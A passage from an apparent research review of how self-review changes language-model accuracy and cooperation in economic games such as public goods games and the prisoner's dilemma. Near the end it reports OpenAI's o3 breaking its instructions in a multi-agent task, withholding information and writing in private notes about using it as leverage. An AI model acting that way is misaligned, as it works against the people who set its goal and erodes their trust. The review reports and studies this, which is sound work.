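| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 58% | under 1% | 38% | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 74% | 0% | 29% | 14% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 68% | under 1% | 35% | 22% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 100% | 0% | 81% | 9% | under 1% |

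On the reasoning tasks, the most accurate model again repaired the smallest share of its errors. On the logic puzzles, however, the more accurate models generally repaired a larger share, so stronger models aren't worse at repair in general. They are better at checking and fixing answers that can be checked mechanically. When an answer can't be checked that way, a strong model may fail to see its remaining errors on a second look.

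The same model can also change right answers to wrong ones at very different rates on different tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this to none of its right answers on the logic puzzles, but to about 77% of them on expert-level multiple-choice questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Its accuracy there still rose, from 11.0% to 13.5%, because it had so few right answers to lose. Many of those may have been lucky guesses that it then replaced with other guesses.

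The kind of error matters for reasoning models as well. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic mistakes in the reasoning of three DeepSeek-R1 models on GSM8K problems. The models still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, although the mistake remained uncorrected in the reasoning. When the models made their own mistakes, the final answer was right only about 7% to 11% of the time. A model's own mistakes occur mostly on problems it can't solve, while planted mistakes fall mostly on problems it can. A developer who tests a review step on planted mistakes is therefore likely to overestimate how often it will fix the model's own mistakes.

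### How the set-up changes the result

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from how they obtained the first answer. Zhang reports that Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0% after review. In CorrectBench, Tie and colleagues recorded 81.6% for the instruction-tuned version of that model on the same kind of problem, before any review. Zhang's revised score is therefore just over half of what a different first prompt and set-up achieved. Kamoi and colleagues had described this problem of weak baselines two years earlier.

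Studies also differ in how much computation they use. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports a procedure that samples eight solutions to each maths problem, puts each through four rounds of review and then takes a majority vote. On 500 problems from MATH, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this procedure, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unreviewed solutions. But the procedure takes 104 model calls per problem, against eight for the plain vote, and the paper does not report a vote among 104 solutions. Without the criticism step, but with the rewriting kept, the model still scored 55.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from working on the problem for longer, and the criticism added 2.4 points.

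More rounds didn't always help. On a set of 40 competition problems, with eight solutions per problem, the same model's score rose from 25.0% after two rounds to 27.5% after three and 32.5% after four, then fell to 27.5% after five, a drop of only two problems. Bilal and colleagues also found that individual corrections were noisy, and that voting suppressed many of the harmful ones.

The wording of the review request affects both how often a model repairs wrong answers and how often it harms correct ones. Zhang gave eleven models the same first answers to yes/no reading questions and asked them to review those answers under five different instructions. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least with a neutral instruction. Instructions that pushed harder for a change increased harm more than repair. Zhang also told the model OLMo-3-7B to keep its answer unless it found a concrete contradiction,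 and treated unclear replies as decisions to keep. The model got the same 533 of 1,319 maths problems right before and after review, so this rule prevented all harm but also all repair.

Material that the developer adds to the context can have a similar effect. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 of them, and it broke 100 when its context also included a helper file written by another model.

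The studies suggest that model size matters mainly because larger models get more first answers right, which leaves fewer mistakes to repair. How easily the model can check its answer explains more of the variation in harm and repair rates than size does. Changes to the first prompt and the review instruction can be enough to turn a gain into a loss on the same task. These rates therefore apply to a particular model, task and procedure, not to the model in general.

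### When to allow a revision

The break-even condition gives a developer a rule:

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the agent's real work. Run them through the exact prompts, model and context that the agent will use.
2. Give the first answer the best prompt available, then record whether each answer was right before and after review.
3. Calculate a, h and r. Allow the revision only if (1 − a)r exceeds ah by enough to justify the extra calls.

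A high repair rate doesn't guarantee high accuracy. In *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), some methods that corrected themselves often ended up less accurate than methods that did so more selectively.

The developer may also consider introducing an error worse than leaving one uncorrected, for instance because people have already acted on the first answer. Zhang suggests multiplying the harm term by a weight to reflect this. With h = 0.05 and r = 0.15, a weight of 2 lowers the break-even accuracy from 75% to 60%.

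An accurate model's repair rate is hard to estimate without a large test, because a model that is right 95% of the time makes only about 25 mistakes in 500 questions. The test questions must also have the same mix of difficulty as the real work. Reitich found that rates pooled across arithmetic problems of different depths could give poor predictions when the mix changed, and that separate rates for each depth did better on average.

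If the rates differ between groups of questions, the developer can allow revision in some groups and not others. Zhang trained a gate, a small classifier that decides whether to review the first answer, using signals such as the model's confidence. On yes/no reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it always revised and 86.0% with the gate. But on questions about inferring causes from correlations, always revising raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the gate prevented that entire gain. In ten of 82 combinations of model and task, the policy that Zhang's method selected did worse than keeping every first answer. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't show that every gate was tested on questions kept out of its training data. A developer who builds a gate should compare it with always revising and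 with never revising.

A developer can't calculate the rates without labelled questions. Li and colleagues recommend using agreement between separately sampled answers as a substitute, but this gives only a rough estimate of a and no information about h or r. The safer default is then to keep the first answer, unless the model can check it step by step, as it can with a logic puzzle.

### What outside feedback changes

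Outside feedback can tell the harness which answers to review. Suppose a checker flags a share d of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, and the model revises only flagged answers. If the harm and repair rates stay the same, the change in accuracy becomes:

(1 − a)dr − afh

A perfect checker catches every wrong answer (d = 1) and flags no right ones (f = 0), so the harm term disappears and review can't lower accuracy, however good the first answers were. Review can also raise accuracy with an imperfect checker. In the earlier example, the model at 80% lost a point through review. With a checker that catches 80% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of right ones, it gains 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.024 and loses 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.004, which takes it to 82%. The real harm rate among flagged answers could be higher than the 0.05 used here, since a model is more likely to abandon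 a right answer if a checker has rejected it.

Telling a model whether its answer was right doesn't show it how to fix a mistake. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* compared ordinary self-review with self-review after the model was told whether its first answer was right. All five models were more accurate with this feedback, with gains ranging from 1.1 points (DeepSeek-R1) to 7.4 points (GPT-4o). The questions had four options, so a model that ruled out its wrong first answer and guessed among the rest would fix a third of its mistakes on average without understanding any of them.

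More detailed feedback helps some models far more than others. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write text under strict requirements, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every requirement the text still broke, and the model could revise up to eight times. Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Larger models didn't always do better. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the larger Qwen3 32B.

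When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same Qwen-written drafts to reach an exact length, Llama succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen 15.8%, so better first drafts don't explain the gap. Failed runs often returned to an earlier draft word for word, and runs that had done so were much less likely to reach the target length afterward. The program running the model can easily detect a repeated draft and skip the remaining attempts.

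Correction rates show a similar spread among agents that use software tools. In *CCTU* (2026), models received detailed feedback after breaking a rule about how to use their tools. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its errors, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 18.6%. Even with a reliable checker, a developer needs to measure how often a model corrects its errors to know whether the extra calls are worthwhile.

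The timing of the information also matters. A test run can check a program only once the model has written one, so it belongs in the review step, but a search engine could have helped with the first answer too. Kamoi and colleagues warn that if the model searches only during review, the comparison will show a gain from review that the model might have made by searching before it answered.

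## Reviewing one choice between sharing and keeping

Harm and repair rates can be calculated only when there is a correct choice, and a public goods game has none unless someone states a goal. An evaluator can still measure how far review shifts the choices. The main evidence on this comes from Li and Shirado's four-player game with GPT-4o.

### How far contributions fell

Without review, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. In another 100 trials, Li and Shirado asked it to reflect and "consider the outcomes" after its first answer. They report that this lowered the contribution rate by 57.7%.

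The new rate appears only in a plot, and the reported "57.7%" could mean either a relative fall or a drop in percentage points. It is almost certainly relative. Two rates from 100 trials each can differ only by a whole number of points, so a gap of 57.7 points couldn't occur unless some trials were missing. A relative fall of 57.7% would take the rate from 96% to about 41%. Given sampling error, the true rate is probably between 32% and 51%, so chance can't explain the drop.

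Almost all the first answers were the same, so the totals also show roughly how often GPT-4o switched. If the first answers in the review trials split into 96 to contribute and 4 to keep, as they did without review, then 55 to 59 of the 96 contributors must have switched to keeping for 41 contributors to remain. The exact number depends on how many of the four keepers switched to contributing. Review therefore reversed about six in ten decisions to contribute.

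The trials show almost nothing about how review affects a decision to keep, because so few began with one. This is a serious gap because a model that took the request to review as a hint that it was wrong would abandon whichever option it had picked. Contributing was also always Option A, and Li and Shirado list a possible bias towards one position as a limitation. GPT-4o didn't simply favour the first option, since it chose Option B in 87% of trials in another of their games. However, they did not run the control conditions that would separate the effect of reflection from that of a nudge to switch.

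### Chain of thought had a similar effect

The chain-of-thought trials, in which GPT-4o answered only once, are the best evidence that the effect is not merely a nudge from being asked to review. Li and Shirado told the model to write a set number of reasoning steps before naming an option, and prompted it again if it wrote too many or too few. It contributed 96% of the time with one step. The rate was roughly 60% lower with five or six steps, and was 33% with 15.

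One review thus had about the same effect as five or six steps of reasoning, and increasing the steps to 15 made little further difference. Contributions fell in the chain-of-thought trials even though the model had no first answer to revise and was not asked to reconsider, so neither is necessary for the drop. Review could still work partly through a different mechanism. The formats also differed, since the reasoning steps had to fit a structured template and the reviewed answers were plain text.

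The last step of one five-step run suggests where the change may occur. After comparing the outcomes, GPT-4o cited uncertainty and "maximizing self-interest", although the prompt had not asked it to maximise anything. The comparison alone doesn't settle the choice, because contributing leaves the model with fewer points but gives the other players more. The choice also depends on how the model weighs its own points against theirs, and in this run it favoured self-interest. A single run can't show how often that happened.

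### Reasoning models in six games

Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from five developers, without prompting any of them to reason. They didn't ask the models to review anything, so the results are only indirect evidence about self-review, but they do show whether the fall in cooperation extends beyond GPT-4o.

Three of the six games measured cooperation: the dictator game, the public goods game and a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200. The arrows in the table run from the ordinary model to the reasoning model, with 100 trials for each figure:

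| Models | Dictator game: average points given | Prisoner's dilemma: % cooperating | Public goods game: % contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off → on | 50 → 10 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

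Cooperation fell in all 15 comparisons, but by very different amounts. In two of the games, DeepSeek-V3's cooperation rate could not fall much because the model rarely cooperated even without extended reasoning.

The Claude and Qwen comparisons are better evidence than the comparison of GPT-4o with o1, because each tests the same model with its reasoning mode off and on. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1 seven months apart, and Li and Shirado assume that the two share similar training data and design. If they don't, any other change OpenAI made could account for part of the gap. The Claude and Qwen results also differ the most. Qwen went from always cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma to never cooperating, while Claude cooperated in 96 of 100 trials even with extended thinking. Reasoning before an answer therefore has no fixed effect on cooperation, so a developer can't predict the effect of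 a review step just from knowing that it makes the model think longer.

The dictator game results also complicate the idea that reasoning makes models greedy. Nobody else makes a choice in this game, so a player who cares only about their own points should give nothing. OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16% of trials. It gave 42 points on average across all trials, so it must have averaged 50, an equal split, in the others. But o1 contributed in only 20% of public goods trials. This may be because a contributor can lose out to free-riders, whereas a dictator controls the whole division, but the experiment did not test this.

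The other three games tested whether a model would give up points to punish unfair behaviour. In the ultimatum game, the model stated the smallest share of 100 points it would accept from a partner, and a lower offer would leave both with nothing. In second-party punishment, the model had given points to a partner who gave none back, and it could give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, it could give up 6 points to penalise a player who had taken points from someone else.

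| Models | Ultimatum game: smallest acceptable offer | Second-party: % punishing | Third-party: % punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 10 → 7 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 9 → 8 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10 → 22 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off → on | 20 → 22 | 92 → 74 | 97 → 100 |
| Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off → on | 28 → 21 | 96 → 57 | 100 → 59 |

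The paper's abstract describes a consistent reduction in norm enforcement, but of the three measures, only second-party punishment fell in all five model families. For DeepSeek and Claude, the other two measures rose. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed in the public goods game, yet it paid to punish a stranger's wrongdoing in all 100 trials. A model that maximized only its own points would not have paid to punish, so "calculated greed" describes R1's contributions better than its overall behavior.

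### Ten rounds in mixed groups

Keeping points might still be the better decision for the model that keeps them. To check this, Li and Shirado ran their ten-round groups 100 times for every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1.

GPT-4o almost always contributed at first, then contributed less as it met players who kept their points. The decline was steeper in groups with more o1 players. The o1 players contributed slightly more when grouped with GPT-4o, but this didn't fully offset GPT-4o's decline. In groups with two players of each kind, the contribution rate started at 57.5% and settled below 50%.

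The average earnings, 3,932 points in all-GPT-4o groups and 740 in all-o1 groups, must be group gains over the points that players received at the start of each round. Even if nobody contributes, four players finish ten rounds with 4,000 points, or 1,000 each on average, so 740 can't be a group's total or an average player's holdings. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so a gain of 740 corresponds to about seven contributions out of a possible 40. That agrees with the contribution rate of about 20% that Li and Shirado report for the all-o1 groups. The average gain per player is about 983 points in the all-GPT-4o groups and 185 in the all-o1 groups.

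The o1 players in mixed groups had an early lead, but as GPT-4o's contributions fell, they lost any advantage over the members of all-GPT-4o groups. Keeping was therefore a poor policy over ten rounds, even judged only by o1's own points. The one-round argument for keeping depends on the other players' choices being fixed, but here the other players responded.

### The human finding behind the title

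Li and Shirado's paper takes its title from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, a 2012 study by Rand, Greene and Nowak in which people played a public goods game. As Li and Shirado describe it, participants who had to decide quickly were more likely to contribute, and slower, more reflective decisions led to more free-riding. Rand, Greene and Nowak concluded that people may cooperate by intuition and that reflection can suppress this impulse.

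Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Rethinking Spontaneous Giving* (2016), Capraro and Cococcioni reported that extreme time pressure favoured self-regarding choices, the opposite of what the original account predicts. Rand's meta-analysis of the same year, which pooled the results of many experiments, supported that account. Li and Shirado attribute the disagreement partly to limited experimental control. Researchers can't easily tell how much a person has deliberated, but they can set the number of reasoning steps a model writes.

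The result for GPT-4o doesn't depend on who is right about people. A model that answers at once isn't under time pressure as a hurried person is, and even if the two behaved similarly, that would not show that their behaviour had the same cause. Li and Shirado point out that a model could have shown the reverse pattern, first identifying the immediate gain from free-riding and then choosing to contribute after considering the whole group.

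It is more useful to compare the answers with human contribution levels. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites an average contribution of 37.7% of the available money across human public goods experiments. Those experiments vary in design, and many let people contribute part of what they have, so they are only roughly comparable to an all-or-nothing game. Still, GPT-4o's first answers were far more generous than people usually are, and its reviewed answers came close to the human average. The reviewed answers could be called greedy compared with the first answers, but not compared with typical human behavior.

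### Later evidence from reasoning models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a harder public goods game. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. Agents also chose between a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another and a group without such powers.

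The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of them free-rode, which the paper defines as contributing five tokens or fewer. The reasoning models contributed less. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and free-rode in 69% of its decisions, and o1-preview averaged 9.2 and free-rode in 51%.

These are comparisons between different models, like the one between GPT-4o and o1. The study also includes a comparison within one model, because OpenAI's o3-mini lets the user set how much it reasons:

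| Reasoning effort of o3-mini | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed 15 or more | Contributed 5 or fewer | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 0% | 7% | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 11% | 0% | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 66% | 30% | 37.0 |

Average contributions rose with effort, contrary to what the paper's title suggests. But at high effort, the agents split into large contributors and free-riders, and payoffs fell. Punishment probably explains part of the loss. Agents at higher effort used more punishment relative to reward, and each punishment token took one token from the punisher and three from the target. The high-effort figures come from a single run, so they are weak evidence, but they count against a simple rule that more reasoning means less giving.

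The results for GPT-4o also fit poorly with the chain-of-thought trials. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues asked every model to justify each decision in writing and showed agents their own reasoning from recent rounds, yet GPT-4o contributed 13.7 tokens on average and never free-rode. The repeated rounds and the chance of reward or punishment may have given it reasons to contribute that don't exist in a single round.

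Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the conflict between individual and group interests. Each of ten copies of a model had tasks that required pieces of information held by the others. An agent could send a piece without penalty and keep a copy. The instructions told every agent to maximise the system's total revenue. This isn't a social dilemma, because an agent gains nothing directly by withholding information.

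OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted. The less capable o3-mini completed 50% as many. To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the simple program's output, so it could do the work. When a program made every request and o3 only had to reply, output was 15%. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. Its output nearly tripled when the sender earned a tenth of a task's value for each piece of information shared.

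Other reasoning models behaved quite differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the program's output in the ordinary version and 99% when it only had to answer requests, and its notes contained no such language. General capability was almost uncorrelated with performance across all eight models, so the answer to the question in the paper's title is "not in general". o3's failure is also hard to describe as calculated greed, because the model broke its instructions and got no direct reward for doing so.

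A model's developer may matter more to how often it cooperates than whether it reasons. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, mostly over several rounds. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The developer explained more of the variation than size, reasoning capability or model generation did. Google's models became more cooperative over time, from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%, a much smaller gap than the one between the two Gemini 2.0 models in the table above.

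In one-round games, as Tewolde and colleagues found, nearly all the newer models defected, but under an instruction to maximise their own points.

These later studies show that some reasoning models cooperate little and others a great deal, but none of them added a review prompt. The direct evidence on the effect of review still comes from one prompt wording, tried on one 2024 model in one game. The later results suggest that review could lower cooperation most in models that start out cooperative, such as Claude Opus 4.6.

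### Why review might lower cooperation

Several explanations fit the basic result for GPT-4o, but they predict different things about cases beyond it:

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Review displaces a cooperative habit learned in training | Any added reasoning lowers cooperation, but only in models whose first answers are generous |
| "Consider the outcomes" draws attention to the model's own payoff | Leaving out the phrase weakens the effect, and naming the group's outcome could reverse it |
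| The model recognises a textbook game and gives the textbook answer | The effect shrinks when an unfamiliar story carries the same payoffs |
| A request to answer again implies that the first answer was wrong | Models that first choose to keep switch to contributing |

#### A trained habit gives way

Li and Shirado favour a version of the first explanation. Developers use human feedback to train models towards answers that people approve of, which may make generosity the default. The chain-of-thought trials fit this account, because contributions fell without any request to review. DeepSeek-V3's results also fit, because the model showed little generosity in the prisoner's dilemma to begin with, so its generosity could not fall much.

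The habit may depend heavily on wording. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma trials, but in only 8.3% of Affonso's. Li and Shirado worded the cooperative option as "Give 100 points to your partner," while Affonso labeled the options with arbitrary letters and listed the points for each combination of choices. Affonso also used repeated games and a range of opponents, some of which always defected, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But if words such as "give" and "contribute" prompt the generous first answer, reasoning that turns the options into numbers could weaken their influence.

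Claude 3.7 Sonnet is hard to explain on this account. Its first answers were as generous as those of the other models, and it stayed generous with extended thinking. A developer's training may therefore shape how a model reasons about other people as well as how it first responds. If so, reasoning would reveal that generosity is a habit in some models, while supporting it as a settled preference in others.

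Li and Shirado also trace reasoning techniques back to programs built to beat human experts at games like poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, and suggest that reasoning models may have inherited this zero-sum outlook. Their own punishment results are evidence against this. A player who wanted to finish ahead of a partner would give up 6 points to take away 30, yet second-party punishment fell in all five families. The training history of reasoning models also can't directly explain GPT-4o's behavior, since it was an ordinary model responding to a prompt. The bargaining language in o3's notes fits a competitive outlook better, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model and used no such language.

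#### The wording of the request

"Consider the outcomes" doesn't specify whose outcomes, and GPT-4o earns more by keeping even though the group earns more when it contributes. The phrase can't be the sole cause of lower cooperation, since contributions fell just as far in the chain-of-thought trials, but it could have strengthened the effect of review. Li and Shirado tested no other wording, such as one that mentioned the effects on other players.

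Even a seemingly neutral request to explain a choice may change that choice. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain their moves in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. They collected the explanations in separate runs and left those runs out of the main results, because earlier research had found that asking a model to reflect or explain can change what it does. An evaluator who wants to know why a model switched faces the same problem.

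#### A familiar game

Public goods games and the prisoner's dilemma appear in many textbooks, usually with the conclusion that a rational player defects. A model that reasons for longer might be more likely to recognize the game and repeat that conclusion. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons that agents gave for their contributions. Arguments based on game-theoretic equilibrium appeared in 36% of the reasons from agents whose cooperation collapsed, chiefly o1-mini, and in 4% of those from agents that became more cooperative. This difference fits the explanation, though a stated reason may not be the real cause of a choice.

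Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also tested a prompt that disguised the game. The usual prompt called it a "public goods game", while the alternative described a community project in which members invested tokens, with the same payoffs. Free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69% to 46%, and the cooperative Llama 3.3 70B barely changed. The researchers correctly stress that o1-mini still defected far more than Llama, but changing only the story cut its free-riding by a third, which is a large effect.

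The wording of the new prompt could also explain that drop. Agents read that their success depended on how well the group collaborated, and they were invited to think about the community's overall success. This could have encouraged contributions even from a model that recognized the game. The disguised version was also run only once, compared with five runs of the original. A better test would keep the new story and remove any encouragement to cooperate.

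Newer models don't seem to defect merely because a task looks like a prisoner's dilemma. De Melo and colleagues also gave models a harmony game, which has the same form but different payoffs, so that cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. A model that recognised the form and repeated a memorised answer might defect there too. The reasoning models they tested, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated almost every time, whereas the older non-reasoning models had cooperated less reliably.

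Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, varied the payoffs more finely. They gave small open models 121 two-player games, ranging from harmony games to prisoner's dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 8B had to answer with just a letter, its choices looked almost random. When a prompt guided it through the payoffs step by step, it cooperated more in games where cooperation had a high payoff and less in games where betraying a cooperator had a higher payoff. When a second model also filtered out answers with faulty logic, Llama's pattern of cooperation across the games had a correlation of 0.89 with that of human players. Under the same procedure, Qwen2.5 7B's choices were instead close to the game-theoretic equilibrium.

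In those experiments, written reasoning made Llama's choices depend more on the payoffs, which determined whether cooperation rose or fell. If review does the same, it should lower contributions in a one-round public goods game, where each player earns more by keeping, and raise cooperation in a harmony game. The difference between Llama and Qwen suggests that the effect also depends on the model, because two models can consider the same payoffs and still give different weight to the other player's points.

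## Reviewing a strategy for a repeated game

A player in a repeated game needs a plan for responding to the other players over many rounds. A model can review its plan before the first round, without outside feedback, or between rounds, using the results so far as feedback.

### Criticising the plan before play

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model described its strategies in words, and GPT-4o turned all the descriptions into Python programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. A developer can read and test a program like this before deploying it, which is harder with an agent that chooses its moves during play.

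The prompts told the models to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. For each attitude, Willis and colleagues collected 25 strategies with a basic prompt and 25 with a review step, in which the model listed criticisms of its strategy and then rewrote it. The table gives average payoffs per round. Two players who always cooperate earn 3 each, and two who always defect earn 1 each.

| Player and partner | GPT-4o, no review | GPT-4o, reviewed | Claude, no review | Claude, reviewed |
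|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, with aggressive | 1.81 | 2.20 | 1.56 | 1.87 |
| Aggressive, with cooperative | 2.09 | 2.57 | 1.42 | 2.18 |
| Cooperative, with aggressive | 1.55 | 2.53 | 1.41 | 2.10 |
| Cooperative, with cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 2.86 |
| Neutral, with neutral | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.98 | 2.50 |

Review made GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperate more, which earned them more points. Their cooperative partners gained even more, so the aggressive player's lead shrank from 0.54 points a round to 0.04. The revision would please someone who asked for aggression in order to earn more, but not someone who wanted to finish well ahead of the other player.

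In Li and Shirado's one-round game, review made GPT-4o less cooperative, the opposite of its effect here. Both results would make sense if review makes a model's choices follow the payoffs more closely, because over 1,000 rounds an aggressive player's betrayals lower its own payoff. Most of the cooperative and neutral strategies resembled tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move.

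Claude's results don't fit that explanation as well. Willis and colleagues conclude that review improved the aggressive strategies and had little effect on the others, which is true of GPT-4o but not of Claude. When Claude's neutral strategies played one another, review lowered their payoff from 2.98 to 2.50, about as much as if a quarter of the rounds had changed from mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Review seems to have made Claude's aggressive strategies milder and its neutral ones harsher, moving its three attitudes towards a middle course.

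Self-criticism may not have been necessary for the gains either. Willis and colleagues also tried a prompt that presented the dilemma as a story, such as a trade negotiation, and then had the model adapt its plan to the game. With this prompt, Claude's aggressive strategies earned 2.24 against cooperative ones, slightly more than the 2.18 they earned after review. GPT-4o's earned only 2.29 with the story prompt, compared with 2.57 after review.

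### What happens when players copy success

A strategy that earns more may also become more common, because people tend to switch to whatever works. Willis and colleagues simulated this with a Moran process, a model from evolutionary biology in which successful players replace others:

1. Start with 12 players, each with one attitude. For every match, a player draws one of the 25 strategies for its attitude at random.
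2. Have every player play every other player, and add up each player's payoffs.
3. Pick one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff. The copy replaces a player picked at random.
4. Repeat until all 12 players have the same attitude.

If attitude made no difference to payoffs, each attitude's chance of taking over would equal its share of the starting players. Aggression would take over 33% of the time when four players started with each attitude, and 67% of the time when eight started aggressive, two cooperative and two neutral. Willis and colleagues ran the process 100 times for each combination. They also repeated it with noise, which gave each move a 10% chance of switching to the opposite one.

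| Share of populations ending all aggressive | GPT-4o, no review | GPT-4o, reviewed | Claude, no review | Claude, reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of each | 14% | 19% | 4% | 16% |
| Four of each, with noise | 16% | 28% | 15% | 37% |
| Eight aggressive | 66% | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Eight aggressive, with noise | 59% | 63% | 41% | 60% |

The share rose in seven of the eight comparisons, although review had made the aggressive strategies milder. This is because a harsh strategy provokes retaliation, so it earns little and other players seldom copy it. A milder one keeps most of the gains from cooperation while still earning slightly more than its partner.

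The head-to-head payoffs show the size of this effect. In a population with four Claude players of each attitude, an aggressive player without review would earn an average of 1.47 points a round, 39% less than a cooperative player's 2.41. After review, the aggressive player would earn 2.04, 19% less than the cooperative player's 2.51. Aggression still loses on average, but more slowly, so it is more likely to spread by chance through a population of 12.

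The one decrease, from 66% to 49%, has a different cause. Before review, the best reply to an aggressive GPT-4o player was aggression, which earned 1.81, compared with 1.55 for cooperation. In a population with eight aggressive players, this advantage offset what aggressive players lost against the others, so all three attitudes would earn about 1.94. This explains why aggression took over about as often as expected from its starting numbers. After review, a cooperative player earned 2.53 against an aggressive one, while another aggressive player earned 2.20, so cooperative players could do well even when surrounded by aggressive ones.

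Willis and colleagues single out GPT-4o with review as carrying a significant risk of ending in aggression, particularly when starting from an aggressive majority. But from that starting point, review lowered the risk when there was no noise. With noise, the share of runs ending in aggression rose by four in 100, which could easily be chance. The rise from 14% to 19% could also be chance. Every run drew on the same sets of 25 strategies, so more runs can't show whether a new batch of strategies would behave the same way.

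The share of aggressive endings also leaves out how bad each ending is. Twelve reviewed GPT-4o aggressors would earn 2.20 each per round, compared with 1.81 for twelve unreviewed ones. A rough measure of group payoff is each attitude's payoff against itself, weighted by how often that attitude took over. Without noise, it gives:

| Average payoff in the final population | GPT-4o, no review | GPT-4o, reviewed | Claude, no review | Claude, reviewed |
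|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of each | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.93 | 2.58 |
| Eight aggressive | 2.23 | 2.60 | 2.47 | 2.26 |

By this measure, review helped the GPT-4o populations that began with an aggressive majority and did not harm the others. It harmed Claude's populations from both starting points, partly because aggressive strategies won more often and partly because the neutral strategies had become worse at cooperating with each other.

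The result of copying depends heavily on who plays whom, so none of these shares is a forecast for deployed agents. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studied a game in which six players pay into a shared pool and risk losing their savings if the pool misses its target. When the whole population was one group of six, copying favoured the model that contributed least, because whoever pays least in a group always earns most. In a larger population whose members mixed at random, copying favoured a model that paid exactly its fair share if the risk was moderate or high.

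Larger groups within a single game can have the opposite effect. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which builds on the work of Willis and colleagues, reports that copying high earners led larger groups to selfish outcomes with low payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues found that selection for high payoffs increased cooperation when the game included a mechanism to support it, such as contracts between players. To find out whether a revised strategy will spread, a developer has to simulate the setting in which it will compete.

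### Reviewing between rounds

Once play has begun, a review can draw on what the other players did. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) contains a typical prompt for repeated negotiation. Before each new negotiation, the model receives the earlier deal prices and its own rewards. It is instructed to summarise and reflect on the past negotiations at every step and to "self-improve" its decisions. By design, the prompt includes no specific tactics, such as having a seller ask for a little more each time.

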